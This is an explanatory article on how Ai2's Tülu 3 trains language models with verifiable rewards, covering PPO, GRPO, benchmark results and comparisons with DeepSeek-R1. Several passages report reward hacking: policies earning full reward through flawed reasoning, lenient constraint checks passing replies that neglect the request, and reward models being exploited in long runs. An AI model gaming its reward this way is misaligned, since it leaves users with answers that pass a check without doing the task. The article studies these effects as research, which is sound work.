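# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in Tülu 3

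## How Tülu 3 trains a model on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes an answer, the program tests it, and training makes the model more likely to write answers that pass. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, named the method in November 2024, when it released Tülu 3, a family of language models with open training data and code. RLVR is the last of Tülu 3's three training stages.

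The models start as Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. A base model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, which makes it a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Post-training is everything that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Ai2 first post-trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, then added a 405-billion-parameter version in January 2025.

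### From base model to RLVR

Training starts with supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts, token by token. This works well for teaching format and manner, but it makes the model depend on what the examples contain. *ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a maths dataset usually has only one worked solution per question, although several routes may lead to the right answer.

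The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The model learns to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Nathan Lambert of Ai2, in the launch post *Tülu 3* (2024), put the preference data at over 300,000 prompts, about 30 percent the size of the SFT set.

DPO is a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second neural network that scores any answer. The language model, called the policy, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Ai2 also tried PPO for training on preferences.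 Without much tuning, it performed slightly worse than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. Ai2 therefore kept DPO for preferences and used PPO for the final stage.

That final stage, RLVR, keeps the RLHF loop and its algorithms but replaces the scorer. Lambert's course slides, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, illustrate the difference with two prompts. The prompt "explain opportunity cost" has no definitive answer, so the score has to come from learned preferences. When the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a program can compare the model's answer with 77.

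### The objective

Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the answer, π for the policy and π_ref for a frozen copy of the model from which RLVR started, which in Tülu 3 is the DPO model. Training looks for the policy that maximises the average value of

v(x, y) − β · KL[π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)]

where v(x, y) is 10 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Ai2 settled on 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further.

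The second term is the KL penalty, which equals a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the starting model.

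In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the policy has to work out how many she sells altogether. If it correctly answers 72, it receives a reward of 10. Suppose the KL divergence is 8 and β is 0.05, the value for the final 8-billion-parameter model. The penalty is then 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which leaves 9.6. With the same KL divergence, an answer of 70 would receive 0 − 0.4 = −0.4.

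A log-ratio of 8 means the policy has become about 3,000 times as likely to write this particular answer, yet at β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.4. How much the penalty restrains training depends on its size relative to gains in average reward, not to the reward for one correct answer. One extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1 to the average reward, which offsets two more units of divergence. Training can therefore move the policy quite far from the starting model to gain accuracy, but only while each extra point requires less than two more units of divergence.

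The KL penalty is the only term in the objective that favours keeping what the model learned in SFT and DPO, since v does not reward good writing, safe behaviour or anything else learned there. The penalty can also matter for the task itself. When Luong and colleagues set β to 0 in a similar setup, their policy's accuracy collapsed to zero. Such a collapse does not seem inevitable, since Lambert reports that later maths training usually drops the penalty without this problem. The models in the run that collapsed were older and weaker, and had been through only a short supervised warm-up.

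### The prompts and their verifiers

A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer passes. Ai2 assembled 29,946 prompts, each with a verifier attached. Of these, 7,473 come from the GSM8K training set and 7,500 from the training set of MATH (competition mathematics). The other 14,973, exactly half of the mixture, are instruction prompts that ask for something whose form a program can test.

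For GSM8K, the verifier extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the known solution. It doesn't check anything before that number, so a response still earns the full reward of 10 if it reaches the right answer through a lucky guess or two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The verifier can also mark a correct response wrong. If a response ends "so she sold 72 clips over 2 months", the verifier extracts 2 instead of 72.

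Ai2 puts eight worked examples before each GSM8K training question to encourage the model to write out its reasoning. It uses the same eight examples when it runs the benchmark, so the model also practises the benchmark's format during training. Some of any later gain on the benchmark could therefore come from ending answers in the expected format more reliably, rather than from better arithmetic.

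MATH answers can be fractions, roots or whole expressions, so the verifier cannot rely on taking the last number. It applies the same lenient answer-matching routine, labelled "flex", that Ai2 uses to score the MATH benchmark. The prompts include three worked examples. The reasoning again does not affect the reward.

Because the check grades only the final answer, it can reward faulty reasoning. Luong and colleagues ran into this problem on MathQA, a multiple-choice dataset. One question asked for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm. The model got the product wrong, halved it to reach 172, and then chose option C, which was 198 and correct. The check gave full reward even though the derivation did not lead to the answer. With only five options, such accidents are common, and on this dataset their reinforcement learning did little or nothing for one of their two models. When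 they removed the options and asked for the number itself, the method beat plain SFT by about five points with both models. GSM8K and MATH answers are also open-ended, so a policy is far less likely to reach the right one by accident, though a flawed argument can still end in the right number.

The remaining prompts are based on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check a model has followed. Ai2 randomly sampled instructions from the previous Tülu generation's SFT data and added constraints from IFEval's taxonomy, such as a minimum length, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Each constraint template has its own function, which checks only whether the reply meets the constraint. For example, if a prompt asks for advice on repotting a fern in lower-case letters only, lower-case gibberish passes the check just as good lower-case advice does.

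The constraint check is by far the loosest of the verifiers. A correct final number is strong evidence that the model solved a maths problem, but the absence of capital letters is no evidence that a reply about ferns is informative. To keep replies sensible, training relies on the KL penalty, which holds the model close to what it learned in earlier stages. This is not always enough, and Ai2 found replies that met the constraint but neglected the request.

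Verifiers also change between versions, like other software. Ai2 has rewritten the constraint checkers and their data format since the original training, according to *Tulu3 Reproduction*, its page of training commands. Anyone reproducing the original models has to specify the old class by name.

### One PPO step

PPO is the procedure for improving the policy, as measured by the objective. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each step begins with a batch of 224 prompts. The policy writes an answer to each, sampling tokens according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different answer next time. The verifiers check the answers and give each a reward of 10 or 0.

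The formula for v leaves out a third outcome. Every response has a maximum length, 2,048 tokens in the 8B and 70B runs, and a response that reaches it without ending properly receives a penalty of −10. An unfinished response therefore scores worse than a wrong answer, which encourages the policy to finish even when it cannot answer correctly.

PPO compares each reward with a prediction, because a reward of 10 teaches the policy little on a problem it nearly always solves. The prediction comes from the value model, a second network that estimates, at each token, the reward still to come. Since an answer earns 10 if it passes the check and 0 otherwise, an estimate of 7 means roughly a 70 percent chance of passing. The advantage is the reward the answer earned minus the value model's prediction.

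Suppose the value model's estimate at the start of the answer in the clip problem is 7. The correct answer earned a net reward of 9.6, so its advantage there is +2.6. A wrong answer would have had an advantage of −0.4 − 7 = −7.4, causing a much larger update in the opposite direction. On a difficult problem with an estimate of 1, a correct answer would have an advantage of +8.6 and a wrong one −1.4, so the correct answer would cause the larger update.

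Those figures assume that rewards are not discounted. PPO generally uses a more elaborate estimate, which Luong and colleagues write out in full. At each token *t* it computes the prediction error

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward at that token, including its share of the KL charge, and V(s_t) is the value model's estimate for the text so far. The advantage at *t* is the sum of this error and all later ones, each later error shrunk by a further factor of γλ. With γ and λ both at 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and only the simple subtraction remains. With a lower λ, nearby errors count for more, so a token after which the estimate drops sharply gets more of the blame. This is the closest that the procedure comes to grading individual steps of the reasoning, and the grade is only the value model's guess about the final check.

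Before the update, the program normalises the advantages by subtracting their batch average and dividing by their standard deviation. The reward of 10 for a correct answer therefore has little meaning by itself. If the reward, the penalty for unfinished answers and β were all multiplied by the same number, the normalised advantages would not change, provided the value model's estimates also scaled by that number.

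The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. PPO limits these changes using the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Tülu 3 clips this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 (ε = 0.2). If a token had a probability of 0.50 and its advantage is positive, raising the probability above 0.60 no longer improves the objective. If its advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability below 0.40.

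Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy. Clipping compares the policy with its state just before the current batch and limits how far that batch can move it. Many small updates could each stay within the clipping range and still take the policy very far from the DPO model where the run started. The KL penalty discourages this drift by comparing the policy with that DPO model.

Ai2 turned off dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, because it would make the same policy assign different probabilities to the same token when generating and when learning. In a bad case, every ratio would fall outside the range before learning had begun, and the model would learn nothing from the batch.

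The value model learns alongside the policy, from the gap between its estimates and the rewards that followed. Its initial weights matter, and they come from a reward model that Ai2 had trained from the SFT model on the preference data for the 8B model. The commands that Ai2 published load this same 8-billion-parameter reward model at all three sizes. They also multiply its score by 0, so the launch post *Tülu 3* is right about the reward when it describes RLVR as "a new method using RL without a reward model".

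Work by Luong and colleagues suggests why a good starting point helps the value model. Their value model was a new output layer on top of the policy, with random initial weights. Accuracy fell as soon as reinforcement learning began and took until about the eighth pass over the data to recover, which they attributed to the untrained layer. Ai2 compared two starting points for Tülu 3's value model and found that the reward model worked better. Preference judgements therefore still affect how quickly and steadily the policy learns, but an answer that fails the check earns no reward for being pleasing.

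Generating text and training on it suit different software, so Ai2 split the processors (GPUs) into two groups that run at the same time, one writing answers and the other training the model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU generated and seven trained. For the 405-billion-parameter model, 16 GPUs generated and 240 trained, according to Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025). Each round at that size took about 550 seconds of generation and 1,500 seconds of training, plus 25 seconds to copy the new weights across.

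Working in parallel makes the answers slightly stale, because the policy has been updated by the time the trainers use them. If the lag varied with the speed of the machines, two runs of the same code could diverge, so Ai2 kept the lag constant by always training on the second most recent batch.

### The name and the practice

Ai2 coined the name RLVR, though the method itself may have a different origin. Ai2 called it "a novel method we introduced", and the hosts of Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution*, a podcast interview with Lambert, also trace the proposal to the Tülu 3 paper.

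From the beginning, Ai2 presented RLVR as a simplified form of earlier work on models that learn from their own reasoning. In STaR (2022), a model writes out solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer, and trains on them as if they were human examples. TRICE (2023) treats the reasoning as a hidden variable and trains the model to make the correct answer more probable across the different lines of reasoning that could lead to it. VinePPO (2024) had already applied PPO to maths problems with checkable answers, replacing the value model's estimates with ones obtained by letting the policy finish a partial solution several times. Other researchers had trained models to write code by running it and basing the reward on the result.

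The closest earlier method is ReFT, which Ai2 did not list among these forerunners. Luong and colleagues at ByteDance published it in January 2024, ten months before Tülu 3. ReFT starts with supervised finetuning and continues with PPO, using a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. Instead of a reward model, it uses a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and, where answers are numeric, a wrong answer that is at least a number earns 0.1. The maths half of Tülu 3's final stage is very nearly the same, except that it gives no partial credit and the reward for a correct answer is 10.

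ReFT raised the GSM8K score of CodeLLAMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 43.6 percent after SFT to 53.3 percent when the model reasoned in words, using the same training questions. The researchers also tried a method closer to STaR, in which the model imitates its own correct answers during training and discards the wrong ones. It reached only 44.7 percent, and they concluded that learning from wrong answers matters. That conclusion is plausible but a bit strong. The imitation method also had no KL penalty, so the comparison changes two things at once, and the gap was much smaller with their other model, Galactica, which scored 48.1 percent on GSM8K with ReFT and 47.8 percent with imitation.

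The term "novel method" overstates how new the core of RLVR is. Lambert wrote in later course slides that the key ideas were not new.

Ai2 has a stronger claim to originality in what it built around that core. Most earlier work tried to improve performance on one kind of problem. Luong and colleagues, for instance, reported results separately for each dataset, and all the datasets were maths. Ai2 combined maths and instruction-following in a single run, placed that run at the end of a pipeline for a general assistant, and also measured the effects on knowledge, coding and safety. It separately varied the KL coefficient, the starting points of the policy and the value model, and whether a reward model's score was added to the check. In the launch post *Tülu 3*, Ai2 claims that RLVR improves average performance and does not just raise one score while lowering others.

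## Ai2's experiments at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters

The evidence for that claim starts with ablations, experiments that change one part of the training recipe and keep the rest fixed. Ai2 ran these on 8-billion-parameter models, which take little enough compute to train that it could try many variations. It then did full runs at three sizes to produce the models it released.

### Changing one part at a time

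In the simplest ablation, Ai2 trained on one task at a time: only GSM8K prompts, only MATH prompts, or only instructions with checkable constraints. In each run, the policy passed the verifier increasingly often on the training prompts. *Tülu 3* reports that it also beat the starting model on the matching benchmark. The benchmark result matters more, because a policy that sees the same training prompts many times could partly memorise their answers. Since each run used one kind of prompt, the gain on GSM8K did not depend on practice with MATH problems.

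Ai2 compared two ways of initialising the value model on GSM8K. Starting from the reward model gave higher GSM8K test scores, and a higher average over all benchmarks, than starting from the DPO model. This is likely because the reward model had already learned to turn text into a single score, whereas the DPO model had only learned to produce text. That would fit the trouble Luong and colleagues had with an untrained output layer. The experiment does not show whether the preference judgements themselves helped. A value model first trained to predict the verifier's results might have done just as well.

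Ai2 also tried adding the reward model's score to the verifier's reward of 10 or 0. This worked worse than the verifier's reward alone and made the results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks. A reward model might help by distinguishing a clear solution from a muddled one that ends in the right number. But its scores also vary with things unrelated to correctness, such as tone and length, so the policy can get a higher reward without solving more problems. The experiment used only one reward model on one task, and a smaller weight on its score might have done no harm.

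In another set of GSM8K runs, Ai2 skipped DPO and started RLVR from the weaker SFT model. These runs reached the same pass rate on the training prompts as runs from the DPO model, but the policies moved further from their starting point and usually scored lower on the test questions. Policies that earn equal reward in training can therefore differ in how well they solve new problems. These results were an argument for keeping DPO in the Tülu 3 pipeline.

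Finally, Ai2 varied β, the weight on the KL penalty. With a lower β, the policy moved further from the starting model. The extra movement did not reliably raise the pass rate on GSM8K or MATH, and it usually came with a lower average score across the benchmarks.

That average includes the benchmark for the task being trained, so a fall means that losses on the other benchmarks outweighed any gain on that one. With twelve benchmarks, a 3-point gain on one raises the average by 0.25 points. A loss of about 0.27 points on each of the other eleven would cancel that gain, and would be easy to miss on any single benchmark.

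The exception was the runs that started from the SFT model, where the lowest β gave the highest average. A weaker model has more room to improve, so moving away from it does less harm. This helps explain the KL result more generally, since a large change in the policy's outputs can make them better or worse. Divergence also grows during training, so high divergence may come from a low β, a long run or both. The ablations support using a moderate β and stopping in time, but they do not establish a level of divergence that is safe for other models or data.

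### The runs at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Ai2 trained the two smaller models on the full mixture of GSM8K, MATH and instruction prompts, but used only MATH at 405 billion parameters. The table shows scores before and after RLVR, from Ai2's model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*. MMLU tests general knowledge, HumanEval+ tests coding, and in AlpacaEval 2 another model judges the quality of chat replies. The average covers twelve benchmarks for the smaller models and ten for the largest, and there were some differences in how Ai2 prompted them, so only the changes within a column are comparable.

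| Benchmark | 8B, DPO → RLVR | 70B, DPO → RLVR | 405B, DPO → RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| MMLU | 68.7 → 68.2 | 83.3 → 83.1 | 86.6 → 87.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 78.6 → 79.2 | 88.4 → 88.0 | 93.9 → 92.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 → 34.5 | 49.6 → 49.8 | 49.8 → 51.4 |
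| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Average | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

At 8B, scores improved on all three tasks in the training mixture. The GSM8K gain is the most convincing, because 3.3 points on 1,319 test questions is about 43 more correct answers, which is hard to attribute to chance. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so its 1.3-point gain is just seven more prompts passed. The 405B model passed five more IFEval prompts after RLVR even though its RLVR data contained no instruction prompts, so the 8B model's gain is weak evidence that training on constraints helped.

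The average rose by 0.4 points, entirely because of gains on the three trained tasks. The other nine benchmarks fell by about 0.2 points on average. Chat and coding scores held steady or rose slightly, while safety fell by 1.7 points and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1.1. Ai2 is right that the average improved, but at this size RLVR mostly raised scores on the tasks it trained on, left the others roughly unchanged, and may have made the model less safe.

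DPO had already lowered the 8B model's safety score from 93.1 to 87.2, a larger drop than RLVR caused. RLVR included no safety prompts that might have reversed some of that drop. Its instruction prompts may even have reduced safety further, since the model was rewarded on them for meeting a constraint and never for refusing a request. The 405B model, which trained without those prompts, gained 1.2 points on safety, but this is only weak evidence because the 405B run differed in many other ways.

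Scores changed much less at 70B. GSM8K didn't move, MATH and IFEval each rose by less than a point, and the average rose by about 0.04 before rounding. The model was already answering 93.5 percent of GSM8K questions correctly, so it had little room to improve on a task that supplied a quarter of the training prompts. That cannot explain the small gain on MATH, where more than a third of the model's answers were still wrong.

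The strength of the KL penalty could partly explain why RLVR changed the 70B model so little. The *Tülu 3* paper gives β for this run as both 0.07 and 0.7. At 0.07, one extra percentage point of accuracy offsets the penalty for about 1.4 more units of KL divergence. At 0.7 it offsets the penalty for only 0.14, which would hold the policy very close to the DPO model and could easily account for such small changes. The lower figure is probably right, because the model card for Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B* also lists 0.07. The model card gives the length of the run as 100,000 answers, while the paper gives it as 400,000. The small effect is hard to explain without knowing which length is correct.

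The way Ai2 chose the released models also inflates the results somewhat. During each run it saved several versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and kept the one that did best on its development benchmarks. The scores in the table come from those same benchmarks. If several checkpoints are about equally good, the highest score is probably due partly to luck, and the reported gain includes that luck. The benchmarks that Ai2 held back during development are a cleaner test, though they measure the whole recipe as well as its last stage.

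Repeating a run with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the data, shows how much scores vary by chance. Ai2 did this for SFT but apparently not for RLVR. At 8B, the average after SFT ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 between seeds. At 70B, it ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across three seeds, and Ai2's published training command uses seed 456, the best of the three. That 2.6-point spread is much larger than the 0.1-point rise from RLVR at 70B. RLVR runs would probably vary less than SFT runs, since they all start from the same finished model and change it only slightly. But even a small variation could account for the whole 70B rise, while the GSM8K gain at 8B is likely too large to be due to chance.

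The training prompts match the tests, so a policy could gain just by formatting its answers better, and running more seeds would not rule this out. Scoring both models again with different worked examples, and with people reading the answers, would show how much of the gain came from formatting. A control run that used the same compute for more SFT on the same maths prompts would help test whether reinforcement learning was needed, since the before-and-after scores show only that the last stage made the model better at the benchmark.

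### The run at 405 billion parameters

The 405-billion-parameter run was partly a test of engineering. At two bytes per parameter, the policy's weights alone take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 available on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Even generating an answer takes more than one such machine, so Ai2 split each layer of the network across the 16 GPUs that generated answers. Training needs far more memory because it stores gradients and other working data on top of the weights. The run used 32 machines with 256 GPUs in total. According to Ai2, most of its code scaled well, but communication between the GPUs sometimes timed out or lost synchronisation, and the run needed close monitoring.

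Training lasted 75 steps. Going by Ai2's timings for generation, training and copying weights, this took about 43 hours if the phases ran one after another, or about 32 hours if generation and training fully overlapped. On 256 GPUs, that is roughly 8,000 to 11,000 GPU-hours. Each step used 1,856 answers, so the policy generated about 139,000 in total, or more than 18 for every problem in the MATH training set.

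Ai2 had planned to train the 405B model on 300,000 answers but ran out of compute and stopped less than halfway. MATH performance was still rising, so a longer run might well have improved it further. Ai2 released the last checkpoint it saved, so picking a lucky checkpoint contributed less to the 405B result than to the results at the smaller sizes.

The compute required left Ai2 little room to try out settings. It followed the usual practice of lowering the learning rate for larger models and kept the 8-billion-parameter value model, which had about one fiftieth as many parameters as the 405-billion-parameter policy. Ai2 suggested that later work could try a larger value model or an algorithm that needs none, such as GRPO, which it later used for Tülu 3.1.

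Some of the other settings are uncertain because the model card and the *Tülu 3* paper disagree. The card lists four training passes over each batch of answers, for 300 updates in total, while the paper lists one pass, for 75 updates. The card also gives a maximum response length of 2,048 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the paper. Because training penalizes unfinished answers, a shorter limit would discourage long solutions more strongly.

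The MATH score rose by 7.4 points, by far the largest gain on any benchmark at any size. GSM8K rose by 1.3 points although the run contained no GSM8K prompts, which suggests that some of what the policy learned carried over to easier maths. Both coding benchmarks fell by about a point. The average over all ten benchmarks rose by 1.1 points, and MATH accounted for about 0.7 points of that.

Ai2 presented the finished model as surpassing DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. How much RLVR contributed to this lead depends on whether the average score includes safety benchmarks. With them, the DPO model already led DeepSeek V3 by 79.6 to 75.9. Without them, the DPO model and DeepSeek V3 tied at 79.0, and RLVR raised Tülu 3 to 80.0. DeepSeek V3 still scored higher on MATH, at 72.5 to Tülu 3's 67.3.

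### Whether RLVR helps maths more at larger scale

From these results, Ai2 concluded that RLVR improved MATH "more significantly at a larger scale", and compared this with similar findings in DeepSeek's report on its R1 model. Ai2 (2025) repeated the claim in its February newsletter. The MATH scores after each stage of training make the claim seem less certain.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Change from RLVR | Change since SFT |
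|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | +1.7 | +12.2 |
| 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | +0.7 | +9.3 |
| 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | +7.4 | +3.9 |

The 70B model gained less from RLVR than the 8B model did, so the claim that larger models gain more depends entirely on the 405B run. DPO had raised MATH scores by 8 to 11 points at the smaller sizes, but it lowered the 405B model's score by 3.5. The 405B model therefore started RLVR with a lower MATH score than the 70B model, and nearly half of its 7.4-point gain only recovered what it had lost during DPO.

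Recovering a lost skill is probably easier than learning a new one. If DPO mostly changed how the model laid out its solutions or final answers, a reward for matching answers could correct that quickly. The combined gain on MATH from DPO and RLVR shrinks as the models get larger, though larger models also had fewer wrong answers left to fix.

In Ai2's favour, the remaining 3.9 points are still more than RLVR added at either of the smaller sizes. The gain also came on top of a higher starting score, where the unsolved problems are presumably harder, and in a run that used a very small value model and ended early. The RLVR run at 405B clearly worked better than the one at 70B, but the two differed in more than scale.

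The biggest other change was the data. Every prompt in the 405B run came from MATH, compared with a quarter in the smaller runs. If the 70B run lasted for 100,000 answers, about 25,000 were to MATH problems, and the 405B model trained on more than five times as many. If it lasted for 400,000, the ratio falls to about 1.4. Ai2 kept a 70B checkpoint from before the end of the run, so the true ratio is higher in either case. The batch size and β also differed, as perhaps did the number of updates per batch.

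Ai2 chose MATH alone for the 405B run because it had worked better for larger models than the GSM8K and instruction data, whereas smaller models did better with more variety. Ai2 hypothesises that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that need specialised data. That may be true, but Ai2 picked the data partly because they gave good results at that size, and then compared the gain with those from runs on a different mixture. A fair comparison would train all three sizes on MATH alone, for the same number of answers, and from starting models that DPO had not made worse. The closest run at a smaller size is the 8B ablation on MATH prompts, which also beat its starting model. Ai2 did not run a 70B version of that ablation for the release, so the 7.4-point gain is good evidence that RLVR can work on a very large model, but weak evidence that it works better because the model is large.

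## Later training runs with GRPO, from DeepSeek-R1 to Olmo 3

After the 405B run, Ai2 suggested trying algorithms that don't use a value model, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), nine months before Tülu 3, to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model.

PPO compares an answer's reward with the value model's prediction. GRPO compares it with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of G answers, which receive the rewards r_1 to r_G, and the advantage of answer *i* is

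A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage, and the update then uses clipping as in PPO.

Suppose the policy generates 16 answers to a prompt and 4 are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10 would not change these advantages, because the normalisation cancels the scale. A rare success has a large effect, since a single correct answer among the 16 would get an advantage of +3.87.

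If all 16 answers in a group pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward. Ai2 points out in its code notes, *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, that such groups shrink the usable part of each batch. Its faster version of the algorithm skips them.

Rescaling each group's rewards can also magnify a trivial difference. If no answer to a hard problem is correct but one earns a small bonus for its format, that answer gets the same advantage as a lone correct one would. Ai2 found that adding a format bonus made the length of answers to unsolved prompts fluctuate and made training less stable, so its code does not add one by default.

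Dropping the value model saves a lot of memory and computation, since that model is typically about as large as the policy. It also removes a difficult learning problem, because the value model has to estimate the outcome at every token, although the reward comes only at the end. But the policy then has to generate many answers to each prompt, and every token in an answer gets the same credit.

GRPO can use a learned reward model instead of a verifier. In *DeepSeekMath*, a reward model scored 64 answers to each question, and the policy's MATH score rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

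### Tülu 3.1

In February 2025, Ai2 released Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. To train it, Ai2 repeated only the last stage of Tülu 3's training, starting from the same DPO model and using the same prompts but with GRPO instead of PPO. The scores below come from the model card, Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*. BigBenchHard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | After DPO | Tülu 3 (PPO) | Tülu 3.1 (GRPO) |
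|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 90.0 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 47.8 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| BigBenchHard | 65.8 | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 81.2 |
| Average of twelve | 64.4 | 64.8 | 66.3 |

The new run scored higher than the original on every benchmark except safety. It raised the average of the nine benchmarks that the original run did not train on by 0.9 points over the DPO model, whereas the original run had slightly lowered it. This is better evidence for Ai2's claim that RLVR helps overall than any result at this size in the first release. But safety fell by 6 points from the DPO model, more than three times as much as in the original run. A longer run on prompts that never reward a refusal could easily have this effect.

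GRPO may not account for all of the improvement, because Ai2 also did further tuning and changed several settings at once. The learning rate was different, and an unfinished answer now scored 0, the same as a wrong one, instead of −10. The run was also much longer. Ai2 released the checkpoint from step 1,920, when the policy had generated about 1.47 million answers, more than ten times as many as in the 405B run. Ai2 had scheduled 10 million answers and picked this checkpoint from the run, so some of the gain may again be due to luck in the choice.

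The KL coefficient β fell from 0.05 to 0.01, but the penalty probably isn't five times weaker, because GRPO also rescales the reward. In PPO, β was set relative to a reward of 10, while in GRPO it is set relative to advantages already divided by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 10 and half the group is correct, the standard deviation is 5, and a β of 0.01 has roughly the same effect as 0.05 did in PPO. The penalty is weaker for prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves.

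Other comparisons suggest that the algorithm matters less than how well a team sets it up. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen models with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, in the same framework. GRPO scored lowest on their main test set, but only 1.3 points below the best algorithm.

Ai2 got better results from GRPO than from PPO on another of its models, OLMo 2 7B. It attributes most of the difference to PPO's value model, which was initialized from a general reward model rather than one trained to predict whether answers are correct. If that is right, PPO with a better-prepared value model might have closed much of the gap, perhaps for Tülu 3 as well. GRPO's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a value model.

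### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, a few weeks before Tülu 3.1, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. *Nature* published the work that September. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero is more informative about RLVR because DeepSeek trained it from the DeepSeek V3 base model with reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised finetuning.

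DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. For accuracy, it compared the model's maths answers with the known ones and ran the model's programs against test cases. For format, it checked that the model put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. It did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. Its answers grew much longer, up to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when it did this.

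Tülu 3's limit of 2,048 tokens ruled out reasoning of this length. R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later, and both its accuracy and its answer length jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps.

DeepSeek also restrained the policy much less, setting β to 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The KL penalty therefore slowed the policy's changes but did not keep it close to its starting point, whereas Tülu 3's penalty always measured against the fixed DPO model. The looser restraint makes sense for a base model, which has no assistant behaviour to preserve. Tülu 3's RLVR was a light final adjustment to a nearly finished assistant, so its small gains are weak evidence of what the same kind of reward can do in a long run that allows extended reasoning.

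DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy learns to earn a high score without doing the task well. Retraining them would also have required more computation and complicated the pipeline. Ai2's small experiment with adding a reward model's score was also evidence against using one. The risk of reward hacking should grow in longer runs, because the policy has more time to find the reward model's mistakes.

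R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised finetuning on readable examples before reinforcement learning, then another round of finetuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. The second round of reinforcement learning used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

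### From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3

Ai2 also applied RLVR to its own base models, whose training data are public, unlike Llama's. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) followed the Tülu 3 recipe for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and extended its final RLVR stage. Ai2 originally trained the 7B version with PPO. In its later code notes, Ai2 lists experimental GRPO runs that start directly from a base model and cites DeepSeek-R1 as the precedent for one of them.

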